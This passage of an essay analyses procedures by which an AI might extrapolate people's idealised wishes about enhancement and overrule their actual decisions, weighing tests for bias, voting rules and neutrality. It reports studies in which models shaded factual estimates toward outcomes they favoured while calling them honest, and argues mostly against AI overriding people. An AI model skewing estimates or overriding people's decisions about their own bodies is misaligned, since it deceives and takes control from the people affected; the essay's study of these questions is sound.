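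Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on T. The invented scores below show how much. They run from 0 to 100, and the designer tolerates anything under 20.

| What the AI does | After 1 month | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Ruth an implant against her will | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Denies Omar the implant he wants | 80 | 45 | 15 |
| Gives Omar the implant he wants | 35 | 10 | 5 |
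| Leaves Ruth without an implant, as she wants | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the end date is ten years away, all four actions pass, and the AI may overrule either person because both will have got used to the result. If the date is one month away, the constraint forbids both impositions but also the operation Omar asked for, since he will still be sore and disoriented. An early date counts against enhancement in general, because people have to recover before they benefit.

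Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could instead look at a period of time. Averaging the three dates gives the right answer in all four cases, with scores of 50 and about 47 for the impositions, and about 17 and 3 for the decisions Ruth and Omar made themselves. But the average depends on how many late dates it includes. Seven more dates, each with a score of 5, would lower the forced implant's average to 18.5, and it would pass. Requiring a low score on every date would prevent this, but would again forbid Omar's operation because of its first month.

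Age reversal makes the date even harder to choose. If Ruth is 70 and refuses it, she will almost certainly be dead in 40 years and have no preferences by which to judge the decision. If the AI treats her against her will, she may be alive at 110 and grateful. Only people who had the treatment can satisfy a constraint with a date that late, unless the designer decides how to score the dead.

A designer could avoid relying on a single date by consulting a person's earlier preferences as well as her later ones. Kanwal and Tran discuss such a criterion from Carroll and colleagues, which lets an AI act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences involved. Inaction always passes, so an AI that follows the criterion will often do nothing. That would protect Ruth, but the criterion would block Omar's treatment if even one later Omar wished he had gone without it.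 The criterion becomes much fairer if the designer uses carrying out the person's own decision, rather than inaction, as the baseline. The AI could then overturn a decision only if both the person who made it and the person who would live with the change agreed.

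## Testing for tilt and acting when results disagree

Even if a designer chooses the conditions, judge, default and endorsement rule carefully, the procedure may still favor one side. Rules that look fair separately can be biased in combination, and the AI that applies them may be biased too. The designer therefore has to test the finished procedure for tilt, which is a difference in how readily it overturns refusals and acceptances that are alike in every relevant respect.

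### A paired test

The designer asks many people whether they would accept the same implant. She records how accurate the beliefs behind each decision are and how settled the values behind it are. She then matches each refuser with an accepter whose beliefs are as accurate and whose values are as settled. She runs the procedure on both, without acting on the results, and compares how often it overturns refusals and acceptances.

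The invented numbers below show why the matching matters. Everyone in the example has equally settled values, so the two groups differ only in how many people based their decision on a false belief.

| | Refusals overturned | Acceptances overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30 of 100 (30%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| People with a false belief | 28 of 35 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Everyone else | 2 of 65 (3%) | 4 of 90 (4%) |

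The 18-point gap in the top row arises almost wholly because more refusers than accepters held a false belief, not because the procedure favours enhancement. The procedure overturns 80% of the decisions that rest on a false belief, whichever way the person decided, and hardly any of the others. If only 10 of the refusers had held a false belief, like the accepters, the same rates would have overturned about 11 refusals (80% of 10 plus 3% of 90).

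The same totals could also occur with a real tilt. Suppose the procedure overturned 14 of the 35 mistaken refusals and 4 of the 10 mistaken acceptances, which is 40% of each. To reach the totals of 30 refusals and 12 acceptances, it would also have to overturn 16 of the other 65 refusals and 8 of the other 90 acceptances. A refuser with accurate beliefs would then have a 25% chance of being overruled, compared with 9% for an accepter with accurate beliefs.

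Ten mistaken accepters are too few to prove much. If the true rates were 80% for refusers and 70% for accepters, the designer would need about 290 mistaken people on each side to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

Even the procedure in the table is unequal in one way, which is how often it is wrong when it overturns a decision. Suppose it makes a mistake whenever it overturns a decision that did not rest on a false belief. Then it was wrong in 2 of the 30 cases where it overturned a refusal and in 4 of the 12 where it overturned an acceptance. An accepter whom the AI overrules therefore has more reason than an overruled refuser to think the AI is wrong.

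The designer cannot remove every inequality of this kind. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, discuss a formula that connects the different measures of fairness. Applied to this test, it is

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of a group with false beliefs, and m is the share of those people's decisions that the procedure fails to overturn. f is the share of sound decisions that it overturns, and v is the share of overturned decisions that it was right to overturn. For refusers, f is 0.35/0.65 × 0.067/0.933 × 0.8, or about 3%. For accepters, it is 0.10/0.90 × 0.333/0.667 × 0.8, or about 4%. If p differs between the groups and the designer makes f and m the same for both, v has to differ too, unless the procedure never overturns a sound decision.

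Dai and Xiao recommend keeping several conflicting measures instead of only one, and deciding how much inconsistency to accept. They cite tests on 18 real datasets in which many models nearly satisfied several measures once researchers allowed small differences. For tilt, f and m matter most, because they compare people who are alike. The designer should still publish v, since a person can use it to judge how far to trust the AI when it disagrees with her.

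### What the paired test cannot detect

The test relies on the designer's definitions of "false belief" and "settled", so it cannot detect a bias in either. Suppose she adds "ageing is not a disease" to her list of false beliefs, and the number of people classified as mistaken refusers rises from 35 to 60. If the procedure overturns 80% of their decisions, it overturns 48 refusals. The test still shows no tilt, because the procedure overturns the decisions of mistaken refusers and mistaken accepters at the same rate.

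Definitions of "settled" can also be biased. If a value counts as settled only after ten years, Omar's enthusiasm for an implant that came out last year cannot qualify, while Ruth's view of ageing probably can. If a value counts only when the person still holds it after a long argument with the AI, the definition favours whichever side is easier to argue for.

The AI may also misjudge which beliefs are false. In *Value Leakage* (July 2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues reported that models' own values influence their factual estimates. In one task, models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model would have landed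 on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. The Claude models often described their estimates as honest while revising them until they reached the good side.

The giraffe task is artificial, and Betley and colleagues describe many of the biases they found as small. But complication rates are also estimates, and an AI that considered enhancement good for people might give a low estimate without disclosing why. The designer can adapt the researchers' method by asking the AI for the rate twice, once for a user who hopes to refuse and once for a user who hopes to accept. The answers should match. She should also have people from both sides agree on the list of checkable facts, and have them classify beliefs without knowing who refused.

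A procedure can also pass the test by being equally overbearing to everyone. If it overturned 80% of all sound decisions, it would have no tilt, but neither Ruth nor Omar should want it.

### Twelve versions of the same procedure

A designer makes many small choices that she could defensibly have made differently. She can find out how much these matter by running several versions of the procedure for the same person. Suppose she uses two orders of information (risks first or benefits first), three lengths of reflection (a week, a month or six months) and two ways of conveying what each life is like (written accounts, or conversations with people who have lived it). That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions.

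Ruth's factual reason for refusing the implant fails in all 12 versions, because each one corrects her estimate of the risk. The designer can therefore be confident that this part of the result does not depend on her design choices. Ruth's belief in a natural arc, which she also applies to her mind, survives in only 7 versions.

| | One week | One month | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks first, written accounts | Survives | Survives | Survives |
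| Benefits first, written accounts | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Risks first, conversations | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Benefits first, conversations | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The pattern is more useful than the total. The belief survives in all six versions with written accounts and in only one of the six with conversations. A designer who built only the version with six months of conversations would have concluded that Ruth really wants the implant. Perhaps the conversations convey something true that writing can't, or perhaps Ruth likes the people with implants and wants to be like them. The designer could investigate by changing which people she meets.

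The check does not cover Ruth's objection to being spoken for, since that is an objection to all 12 versions.

Running 12 versions and then choosing one because of its answer would be worse than running only one. Yudkowsky discusses a similar case, in which programmers dislike the outcome of their first design and are tempted to try another. He would allow them about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. In his view, looking through sixteen designs for a good one would show that they were incompetent. A free choice among 12 versions gives the designer about 3.6 bits. She can avoid this problem by fixing the list of versions in advance and reporting every result.

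### How much models' answers shift

An AI that carries out an extrapolation has to make value judgements and predict how people would change their minds. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that choices as minor as those in the 12 versions can change both the judgements and the predictions that current models make.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. They used descriptions at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders. In 26 of the 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed a model's ranking of moral principles or how it failed to form one. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made their answers less stable.

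How someone tells a story can affect a model's moral verdict more than small changes to the details. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when a model answered again without any edits. Retelling the dispute from another point of view changed 24.3%, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. Models built to reason at length still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions varied. An AI might therefore judge Ruth's refusal differently if it reads her own account rather than a third-person summary.

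*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant emotional material to a prompt can also shift models' moral judgements by over 30%.

Other evidence is more reassuring. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that order and labels had mostly small effects, and that 82.7% of question-model pairs produced the same answer in all 33 trials. GPT-5-mini was an exception, with order effects of up to 23.3 percentage points on yes-or-no questions.

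Some of the disagreement may arise because the questions are close calls. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang (2026) tested ten models on 20 moral dilemmas in about 1.35 million trials. The form of the question biased every configuration to some degree, but the bias nearly vanished on dilemmas where the model leaned strongly one way and was largest where the model was almost undecided. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva likewise found that verdicts blaming nobody changed far more often than verdicts blaming the other party. A designer should therefore trust a single answer least in close cases, such as Ruth's 7 out of 12.

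Huang also found a bias that reversing the printed options does not remove. Some newer models tended to give the affirmative verdict, whatever word or label expressed it. Such a model might say yes when asked whether the AI should overturn Ruth's refusal, and also when asked whether the AI should uphold her refusal. Asking for a decision in free text worked better. Two other models classified these decisions and agreed 99.3% of the time, and the results matched the models' graded ratings well.

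The most relevant test for extrapolation checks predictions of people's considered views. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 US voters answered questions before and after receiving balanced briefings and discussing the issues. They had five models play voters with the same backgrounds, gave them the briefings, and compared how the answers changed. The figures below are for statements about the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 10, where a positive number means greater hostility.

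| | Change after the briefing |
|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

GPT-5.1 predicted a change in the wrong direction and DeepSeek predicted almost no change, while the other three models exaggerated the real change by a factor of five to seven. When the researchers described the voter before the briefing rather than after, Gemini stopped reversing the direction on some questions but still exaggerated the change. When they replaced the briefings with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, both models they tested predicted a drop of 0.75, larger than the drop real deliberation had produced.

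The comparison is not exact, because the voters had discussions and the models only read. Newer models have replaced most of those in the table. But an AI that made the same kind of error about Ruth could predict that a month's reflection would change her mind when it would barely affect her. If it exaggerated the effect of reflection equally for Omar, it would overrule both too often, but the procedure would be tilted if it did this for only one of them.

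Training a model to answer consistently does not solve the problem. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model became more decisive after such training but also accepted the user's framing of a question slightly more often (7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%). Agreement among all 12 versions is also weaker evidence than it seems if one model produces them all, because they may share its errors.

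### Unanimity, majority and averaging

Suppose the designer also runs the 12 versions for Omar and gets the same split as for Ruth. In both cases, 7 extrapolated selves decline the implant but are only mildly against it (−2 on a scale from −10 to 10), while 5 want it and are strongly in favour (+6). Three plausible rules treat Ruth and Omar very differently.

| Rule for overturning a decision | Ruth's refusal | Omar's acceptance |
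|---|---|---|
| Unanimity: all 12 versions go against it | Stands | Stands |
| Majority: more than half go against it | Stands | Falls |
| Averaging: the average score goes against it | Falls | Stands |

The average is (7 × −2 + 5 × 6)/12, or about +1.3, so averaging recommends the implant to both even though most versions decline it. If the strengths were reversed, it would recommend refusal to both. Strong feeling may be a sign of what matters to someone, but it may also come from a vivid conversation.

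Wasson and colleagues give another reason to distrust averages. When they averaged each model's choices over its 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have an orderly ranking of moral principles, but the ranking matched none of the individual sets. Averaging the versions of Ruth could similarly produce a preference that none of them holds.

The result of the majority rule depends on which versions the designer includes. If she adds film as a third way of conveying experience and it gives the same results as conversation, Ruth's belief survives in 8 of 18 versions instead of 7 of 12. Her refusal then no longer stands, although nobody has learned anything new about her.

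Unanimity treats Ruth and Omar alike because it protects whatever each of them decided, but it misses some real mistakes. If each version independently had a 95% chance of detecting a mistaken acceptance, all 12 would detect it only about 54% of the time, and adding more versions would lower that rate. Even so, unanimity is the best of the three for overturning decisions, since the AI can still tell people about mistakes that only some versions detect.

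### Spread, muddle and forced answers

In his 2004 proposal, Yudkowsky names two ways an extrapolation can fail to give a clear answer. *Spread* means that the result is unpredictable. His example is a person with a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. *Muddle* is the kind of self-contradiction he saw in the Fred who refused to think about box B.

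Ruth's 12 results look like spread, because the answer varies with details that don't favour either side. If Nadia would regret having the implant and would equally regret going without it, her wishes are muddled. More computing power might reduce Ruth's spread, but it would not remove Nadia's muddle, because her wishes would still conflict even if they were predicted accurately.

Yudkowsky calls forcing a confident answer "a huge no-no". He accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent, and would count that as a legitimate result. He lets the procedure try a few settings, such as different distances of extrapolation and two orders of evaluation, if it looks only for a coherent answer and stops at the first adequate one. He also wants a Last Judge to check that the answer makes sense.

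The evidence on current models supports his rule. The form of a question matters most when a model is nearly undecided, so a forced answer in a close case may mostly reflect how the question was posed. The model's own preferences can also decide a close case. Betley and colleagues found that when users asked GPT, Gemini and some Claude models to choose at random between two leisure activities, the models favoured the one they had rated more highly. An AI that breaks a tie for Nadia might likewise follow its own preference about enhancement. Huang recommends that systems refer unclear cases to someone else instead of forcing a verdict. The designer already has a default for Ruth and Omar, which is to carry out the decisions they actually made.

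### Informing, offering and overriding

An AI can use a result without imposing it, by telling Ruth what it found or making her an offer. Making an offer needs stronger evidence than telling her, and overriding her decision needs the strongest.

To inform Ruth, the AI only needs to describe the results honestly, including the disagreement. It could say that her belief in a natural arc survived every version with written accounts but only one of those with conversations, whereas "You would really want the implant" would be false. Ruth might then decide to meet some people with implants, or decide that she had better not.

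Information can still influence people more than the designer intends. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that 44% of participants said a conversation with a language model had changed their views on US political issues. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), an AI guessed what mattered to each participant and suggested other things to consider, and some participants revised their ideas of respectful behaviour as a result. Hearing that a wiser version of oneself disagrees could be even more persuasive.

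Yudkowsky opposes informing people for a related reason. He thinks that if the system argued with humanity, or even showed its reasoning, people would stop inventing their own philosophies and start asking their extrapolated selves for answers, so he would rather it helped silently. That might be sensible for emergency aid to a whole civilisation, but in Ruth's case it would let the AI act on a prediction about her without giving her a chance to challenge it. It would be better to ask her first whether she wants to know.

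Making an offer requires some evidence that she might accept, and 5 versions out of 12 are probably enough. Repeating the offer every week would put pressure on her. For Omar, the equivalent is an offer to postpone the operation while he talks to people who declined it.

Overriding a person's decision should require all 12 versions to agree, as well as the person's endorsement. If Omar has asked for the implant and the AI could provide it, withholding it because of what an extrapolated Omar prefers overrides his decision, just as operating on Ruth would override hers. The override is easy to overlook in Omar's case because the AI only has to withhold the implant.

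### When a majority would bind a refuser

So far, each person's result has affected only that person. Coherent extrapolated volition combines everyone's wishes into a single result, so what most people would want under improved conditions could bind someone who refuses.

Christian Rovner, the early reader who wanted people to have power over themselves, was uncomfortable with Yudkowsky's admission that an 80% majority might disenfranchise the other 20%, or make sure that they too grew up selfish. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about an inalienable right only from the people who believe in it, and that if most extrapolated people do not, the right may lose.

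Rovner said that libertarianism means not imposing one's will on others. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. But Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a system that allows coercion.

He would start collectively mainly because he considers the choice a "one-way hatch". A collective system can later give individuals control over their own lives, but if the designers begin with separate individual results, nobody can later rewrite the rules for how those individuals interact, and the designers' mistakes become permanent. He says he would start with individuals if the change were possible only in the other direction. He also worries about infants, whose own extrapolated wishes might not include growing into human adults, and about people with Alzheimer's disease.

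Another argument for the collective approach is that groups may be easier to predict than individuals. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might be 99% sure that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something, even if it could not reliably predict any one person's answer. But even if the AI knew that about 80% of people would accept an implant, it could not infer from that whether Ruth would.

The one-way argument is reasonable for public rules but weak for decisions about a person's own body. A collective system can hand control back to refusers only if some refusers remain. If a majority had everyone enhanced, and the enhancement changed what people wanted, there might be nobody left to ask for control. Yudkowsky's example of a majority that makes the minority selfish shows how collective control could also become irreversible.

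Individual results would protect both people who want enhancement and people who refuse it. Most Americans polled would take treatments aimed at ageing, but most would not want a brain chip. If those majorities still held these preferences after extrapolation and wanted the same for everybody, a collective system could impose age reversal on Ruth and deny Omar his implant.

A small experiment also suggests that pooling people's views works badly where they disagree. Blair and colleagues asked 21 people which actions by a simulated fruit-picker were respectful, and they disagreed widely. A model trained on everyone's answers predicted individual judgements with 48% accuracy, no better than chance. Separate models for each person reached 59%, and models based on a reflective conversation with each person reached 68%. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas involving self-driving cars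 and agreed more often. The best pooled model reached 77% and the best individual models 79%. The participants all came from one university, so the figures are only a rough guide. Disagreement about enhancement seems closer to that in the first study. But even 68% accuracy is far too low to justify overruling anyone, so individual results are better used to inform people's decisions than to replace them.

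The designer can answer Yudkowsky's worry about permanent mistakes by limiting the individual rule to adults who can understand the decision and to choices that mainly affect themselves. Infants and people with advanced dementia would need separate rules, and the public would still decide matters such as safety standards and whether employers may require implants. These rules could change, but no majority, however idealized, could use them to enhance Ruth against her will or to forbid Omar's implant merely because most people would not want one.

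## Whether any such procedure can be neutral

A rule that lets each adult decide about her own body protects both Ruth and Omar from majorities, but it is not neutral about who should decide. The paired test is not neutral either, because it treats a mistaken refusal and a mistaken acceptance as equally bad. If every design choice depends on a value that somebody rejects, perhaps no procedure is neutral, and the designer should stop claiming neutrality.

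### Preferences about procedures are values too

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed statement of human values can reliably keep a powerful AI acting in accordance with them. A designer might hope to escape by leaving values out and specifying only how to settle conflicts between them. Spizzirri answers with a regress, which applies to idealization as follows:

1. Ruth's and Omar's values conflict, so the designer needs a procedure for dealing with the conflict.
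2. People also disagree about procedures, so she needs a reason to choose one.
3. Any such reason is a preference about procedures, which is itself a value that some people reject.
4. If she defends it with a further preference, the same problem returns. She must either stop at an arbitrary point or go on forever.
5. Therefore no procedure has a neutral foundation.

Spizzirri makes a similar objection to constructivists, who think that people construct moral truths through rational procedures rather than discovering them. Christine Korsgaard, T. M. Scanlon and Jürgen Habermas disagree radically about what the right procedure would produce, so somebody still has to choose among their versions.

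Yudkowsky noticed a related problem in 2004. Nobody can define wisdom as whatever a wiser person would call wisdom, because "wiser" already assumes a definition. But he thinks an AI could ask how a person would define wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, ask the same question of the wiser person this definition describes, and repeat until the answer stopped changing.

This would end the regress, but the final answer might depend on where the designer started. Suppose the question is how much weight, from 0 to 1, to give a judge with extra neurons. In each round, a person who gives that judge weight *w* chooses 3*w*² − 2*w*³ as the weight for the next round. This invented formula moves weights below 1/2 toward 0 and weights above 1/2 toward 1.

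| Starting weight | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1 |

Both endpoints are stable, and the people who reach them approve of them. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard, and he doesn't mind as long as the result is a nice place to live. Ruth has more reason to mind, since one endpoint ignores the enhanced judge and the other gives that judge full weight.

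A better reply is that people may not disagree at every level. Ruth and Omar disagree about how long a life should be, but neither wants an extrapolated self to overrule a decision. If the designer stops at that shared preference, her choice is not arbitrary to either of them. Ruth's neighbour, who wants a worldwide ban, would still reject it. The regress therefore counts against the claim that a procedure is neutral between all possible views, but much less against the claim that it is neutral only between Ruth's and Omar's.

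Spizzirri instead proposes keeping the statement of values open to revision by the people it governs. Spizzirri argues that periodic retraining isn't enough, because it only replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". The values would have to develop continuously through interaction with people, and Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build such a system. Revision also helps less with enhancement than with public rules. A better procedure five years from now could not undo what an implant had done to Ruth's brain, or revive Omar if he had died after the old procedure denied him age reversal.

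### Enhancement as a private choice

John Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose in an "original position", where they don't know their place in society or their conception of the good. They know only that they want more "primary goods", such as liberty and income, which are meant to be useful whatever a person's aims are.

Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that this starting point is not neutral. In a passage Patten quotes, Nagel says it seems to assume that the best anyone can wish for is "the unimpeded pursuit of his own path", within the limits of other people's rights. Adrian Piper explains in *Rawls's Instrumentalism* that Nagel thought primary goods biased the choice against conceptions of the good that depend on relationships between people. People with such conceptions might find they had agreed to arrangements that contradict their deepest convictions. Kis (2002)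 similarly argues in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that Rawls's method requires primary goods to be neutral but cannot ensure that they are.

The same objection applies to a procedure that treats enhancement as a private choice:

1. The procedure asks each person what she wants for herself.
2. This suits people who think enhancement is each person's own business.
3. Other people think that a family, a congregation or humanity as a whole should decide together.
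4. The procedure has no way to carry out a joint decision against the wishes of a member.
5. Therefore it favours individualistic conceptions of the good.

Imagine a village of 200 people who value growing old together. Each villager would most like nobody to reverse their ageing, but would rather have the treatment than grow old alone. If they all expect the others to accept, all 200 will accept. The AI then carries out 200 sincere decisions, and nobody gets the outcome they most wanted. The paired test would not detect this problem, because the procedure hasn't overturned anybody's decision.

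Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, argues that three versions of the charge that liberal states are biased towards individualistic ways of life all misinterpret liberal theory. He grants that the critics raise important questions about the state, society and culture that both sides have ignored. A designer could reduce such a bias in the procedure, but not remove it, by letting the villagers make a binding agreement to refuse treatment for ten years. The agreement would save the village if everybody signed, but it would not bind a villager who declined, and the village's traditionalists may dispute the rule that only consent can bind people.

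Offering treatment raises a similar problem, even though Ruth can turn it down. Once she has the option, dying at 85 becomes something she chose and may have to explain to her family, and perhaps part of what she valued in a natural arc was that nobody had to choose it. If the AI made no offers, she would not face that choice, but Omar would lose his treatment. She could ask the AI never to mention age reversal to her, but that would also be a choice.

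Starting with a collective decision is no more neutral than starting with individuals. Yudkowsky objects that starting with individuals would settle a moral question in advance, and he thinks the possibility of occasionally affecting others without their consent is fundamental to human life. But a collective procedure exposes people to the majority's decision before anyone has settled whether the majority should have that power. An individualist has as much reason to object to this as the traditionalists have to object to starting with individuals.

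### People who object to extrapolation itself

Ruth's objection to being spoken for leads to a third argument against neutrality:

1. Ruth objects to letting any extrapolated self speak for her.
2. To decide whether this objection counts, the procedure consults an extrapolated Ruth.
3. The extrapolated Ruth is then already speaking for her.
4. Therefore the procedure has overruled Ruth before it produces a result.

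Other people may have broader objections. A religious man might believe that more reflection would damage his faith, and a private woman might regard any detailed prediction of her choices as an intrusion. Running the procedure would wrong the woman even if the AI never used the result.

Yudkowsky considers an AI that learns to predict people and then predicts that they wouldn't want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them. He expects the attempt to fail "early, visibly, and harmlessly", without any special code. The table applies his answer to an individual.

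| Does the actual person object? | Does the extrapolated person object? | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stops |
| Yes | No | Continues |
| No | Yes | Stops |
| No | No | Continues |

The AI's actions depend entirely on the middle column, so the actual person's objection makes no difference. Yudkowsky is also describing an objection from humanity in general. If Ruth were one of a few people who objected, the system would probably carry on.

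His answer works better for someone who objects only to the use of predictions. If an AI made a model of Ruth, found that it predicted she would object and then deleted it, the AI would never have used the model to settle anything against her wishes. For the private woman, this is like reading her diary to find out whether she would mind. Yudkowsky could reply that some objections rest on mistakes, such as the belief that prediction gives the AI control over a person's thoughts. But the AI can explain that mistake to the actual person without extrapolating her.

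In Yudkowsky's scheme, the AI establishes which desires Fred wants included in his volition, then asks what kind of AI that volition would want. A designer can do better by first asking the actual Fred whether the AI may extrapolate him at all.

This repair has a limit, because Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include how people influence one another. If Omar agrees to be extrapolated and Ruth is his friend, the AI may have to predict what she would say to him. It could rely on what Omar already knows about her, as he does when he imagines her reaction. That would respect her objection to being spoken for, but a stricter objector might still complain.

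### Neutrality for openly non-neutral reasons

Patten calls his neutrality "downstream", meaning that it follows from a value that is not itself neutral. He does not look for a foundation that everyone shares. For example, the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden. The drafters of a constitution might protect all opinions equally because they think this helps people discover the truth.

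Patten's standard starts from the value of a fair opportunity for self-determination. He defends this value on the grounds that worthwhile activities do not normally improve a person's life unless they have some place in her conception of the good, and that directing one's own life may be valuable in itself. Both grounds support Ruth's refusal as much as Omar's acceptance. A designer who adopts this value can stop the regress there. Because she has stated her assumption openly, Nagel's objection doesn't expose a hidden one.

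Her neutrality also has limited force. Patten would allow a small public subsidy that saved opera from disappearing, although it would be slightly unfair to taxpayers who don't care for it. Similarly, an AI might put some extra resources into medicine for the old if the last specialists were about to retire, even though Omar would gain nothing from it. Slight unfairness of this kind would not justify operating on Ruth against her will or refusing Omar his implant.

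Patten admits that his case depends on a wider theory of justice, in which fairness concerns the resources and opportunities people receive, not how well their lives succeed. Someone who thinks fairness requires more equal success could reject it. He gives the critics' best argument himself, comparing a state that accepts very unequal success to a bystander who claims to be impartial while watching a bully attack someone weaker. If nearly everyone had implants, Ruth might make the same objection to an AI that treated her decision fairly and then left her to compete with them.

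Fewer people reject the starting value than one might expect. Lister points out that self-determination in Patten's sense does not require reflection, so someone who has a fulfilling family life and never questions her traditions has it. The religious man who wants to shield his faith from further reflection would therefore receive the same protection as Ruth and Omar.

It is much harder to answer someone who denies that living by one's own conception of the good matters very much. Suppose Ruth's brother Daniel thinks that what matters is whether a life is good, and that she is throwing away decades. He wants the AI to treat her against her will, and he would accept the same treatment if he were making the mistake. Patten charges people with self-contradiction when they demand an opportunity for themselves that they would deny to others, but Daniel makes no such demand.

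The designer can protect Daniel's decisions about his own body and let him argue with Ruth. But the designer can't give him a reason to accept her procedure based on values he already holds, and it would be dishonest to tell him that the procedure is neutral between his view and Ruth's, because she has taken Ruth's side on who decides.

Lister describes a way to contain this disagreement, based on the work of the philosopher David Estlund. The designer would defend one basic requirement as true, and would accept other reasons only if everyone who shared that requirement could accept them. The requirement might be that each adult has the final say over changes to her own mind and body. A rule that treated fear of surgery as a distortion but not fear of death would then fail, because Ruth shares the requirement and has good reason to reject the rule. The designer would reject Daniel's view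 about who decides, but could not use that to justify conditions that favour Omar.

### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, raise similar doubts about existing language models. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that nobody can fully achieve it, because neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance, the political centre is itself a position, and doing nothing favours the stronger side. They also argue that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an action or be sure of the intentions behind it. They add that models learn from biased data and that, because their answers vary at random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

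Fisher and colleagues' point about the middle applies well to enhancement, because giving both Ruth and Omar a weaker implant and a lifespan of 120 would impose a third view that neither holds. Their point about consequences and intentions is a weaker objection to a designer who has chosen neutrality of treatment, because an outsider can inspect the information, time and thresholds that each side receives. They also allow that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them, which is close to Patten's position.

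They don't recommend giving up on neutrality, and they borrow a point from Joseph Raz, himself a critic of liberal neutrality, that it "can be a matter of degree". A procedure that overturns 25% of sound refusals and 9% of sound acceptances is further from neutral than one that overturns 3% and 4%. But it isn't always clear which of two procedures is more neutral, because one might overturn sound refusals and sound acceptances at more equal rates while the other defines a sound decision more fairly.

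Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. The last column of the table adapts them to extrapolation.

| Approximation | What a language model does | What an extrapolation procedure could do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | Decline to extrapolate the person |
| Avoidance | Gives related information without a direct answer | Give the complication rate without saying what she would want |
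| Reasonable pluralism | Presents all reasonable viewpoints | Report the verdicts of several extrapolated selves |
| Output transparency | Labels a biased answer as biased | State which conditions influenced the result |
| Uniform neutrality | Responds consistently, whoever asks and whichever side the question concerns | Use the same conditions and thresholds for refusals and acceptances |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirrors the user's own bias | Judge each decision by the person's own ideals |
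| System transparency | Comes with an account of its overall biases | Come with a published list of its conditions and test results |
| Neutrality through diversity | Exists alongside models with other biases | Exist alongside procedures by other designers |

They rate each approximation on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control. None does well on all five, but uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on control. It also carries over best to extrapolation, because it amounts to treating refusals and acceptances alike. Reflective neutrality can supply some of that control if the rule for everyone is that the AI must judge a decision by the person's own ideals. System transparency carries over to extrapolation with little change.

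Reasonable pluralism and output transparency are useful as long as the AI only informs people. It can describe five extrapolated Ruths, but it must either operate on the actual Ruth or leave her alone. Labeling an output as biased also doesn't prevent it from influencing people. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models affect people's political decisions even when they know about the bias.

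Avoiding a position is riskier than it looks, because a bare fact can sound like a recommendation. For example, a model asked how much to spend on schools might answer with the present share of the budget. If an AI answered Ruth's questions by telling her how many people accept age reversal, that could also sound like a recommendation.

Having a diversity of procedures helps least. If a single AI acted for all of humanity, Ruth would have no other procedure to choose. Even if several procedures were available, Nadia, who is undecided, might settle her answer just by choosing a designer.

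Fisher and colleagues also tested which approximations GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1 used. Newer models have since overtaken all four. The researchers decided that a model should answer questions about voting and universal rights directly, refuse harmful questions, and respond to political opinion questions with either several viewpoints or an openly labelled bias. They worded each of the 150 opinion questions in 20 ways, making 3,000 prompts.

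GPT-4o came closest to the desired behavior. It gave direct answers to 88.6% of the voting questions and 64.6% of the rights questions, refused every harmful question, and presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of the opinion questions. Llama failed to refuse 30% of the harmful questions, and R1 83%. On the opinion questions, 8.1% of Llama's answers and 20.8% of R1's implicitly favored one side.

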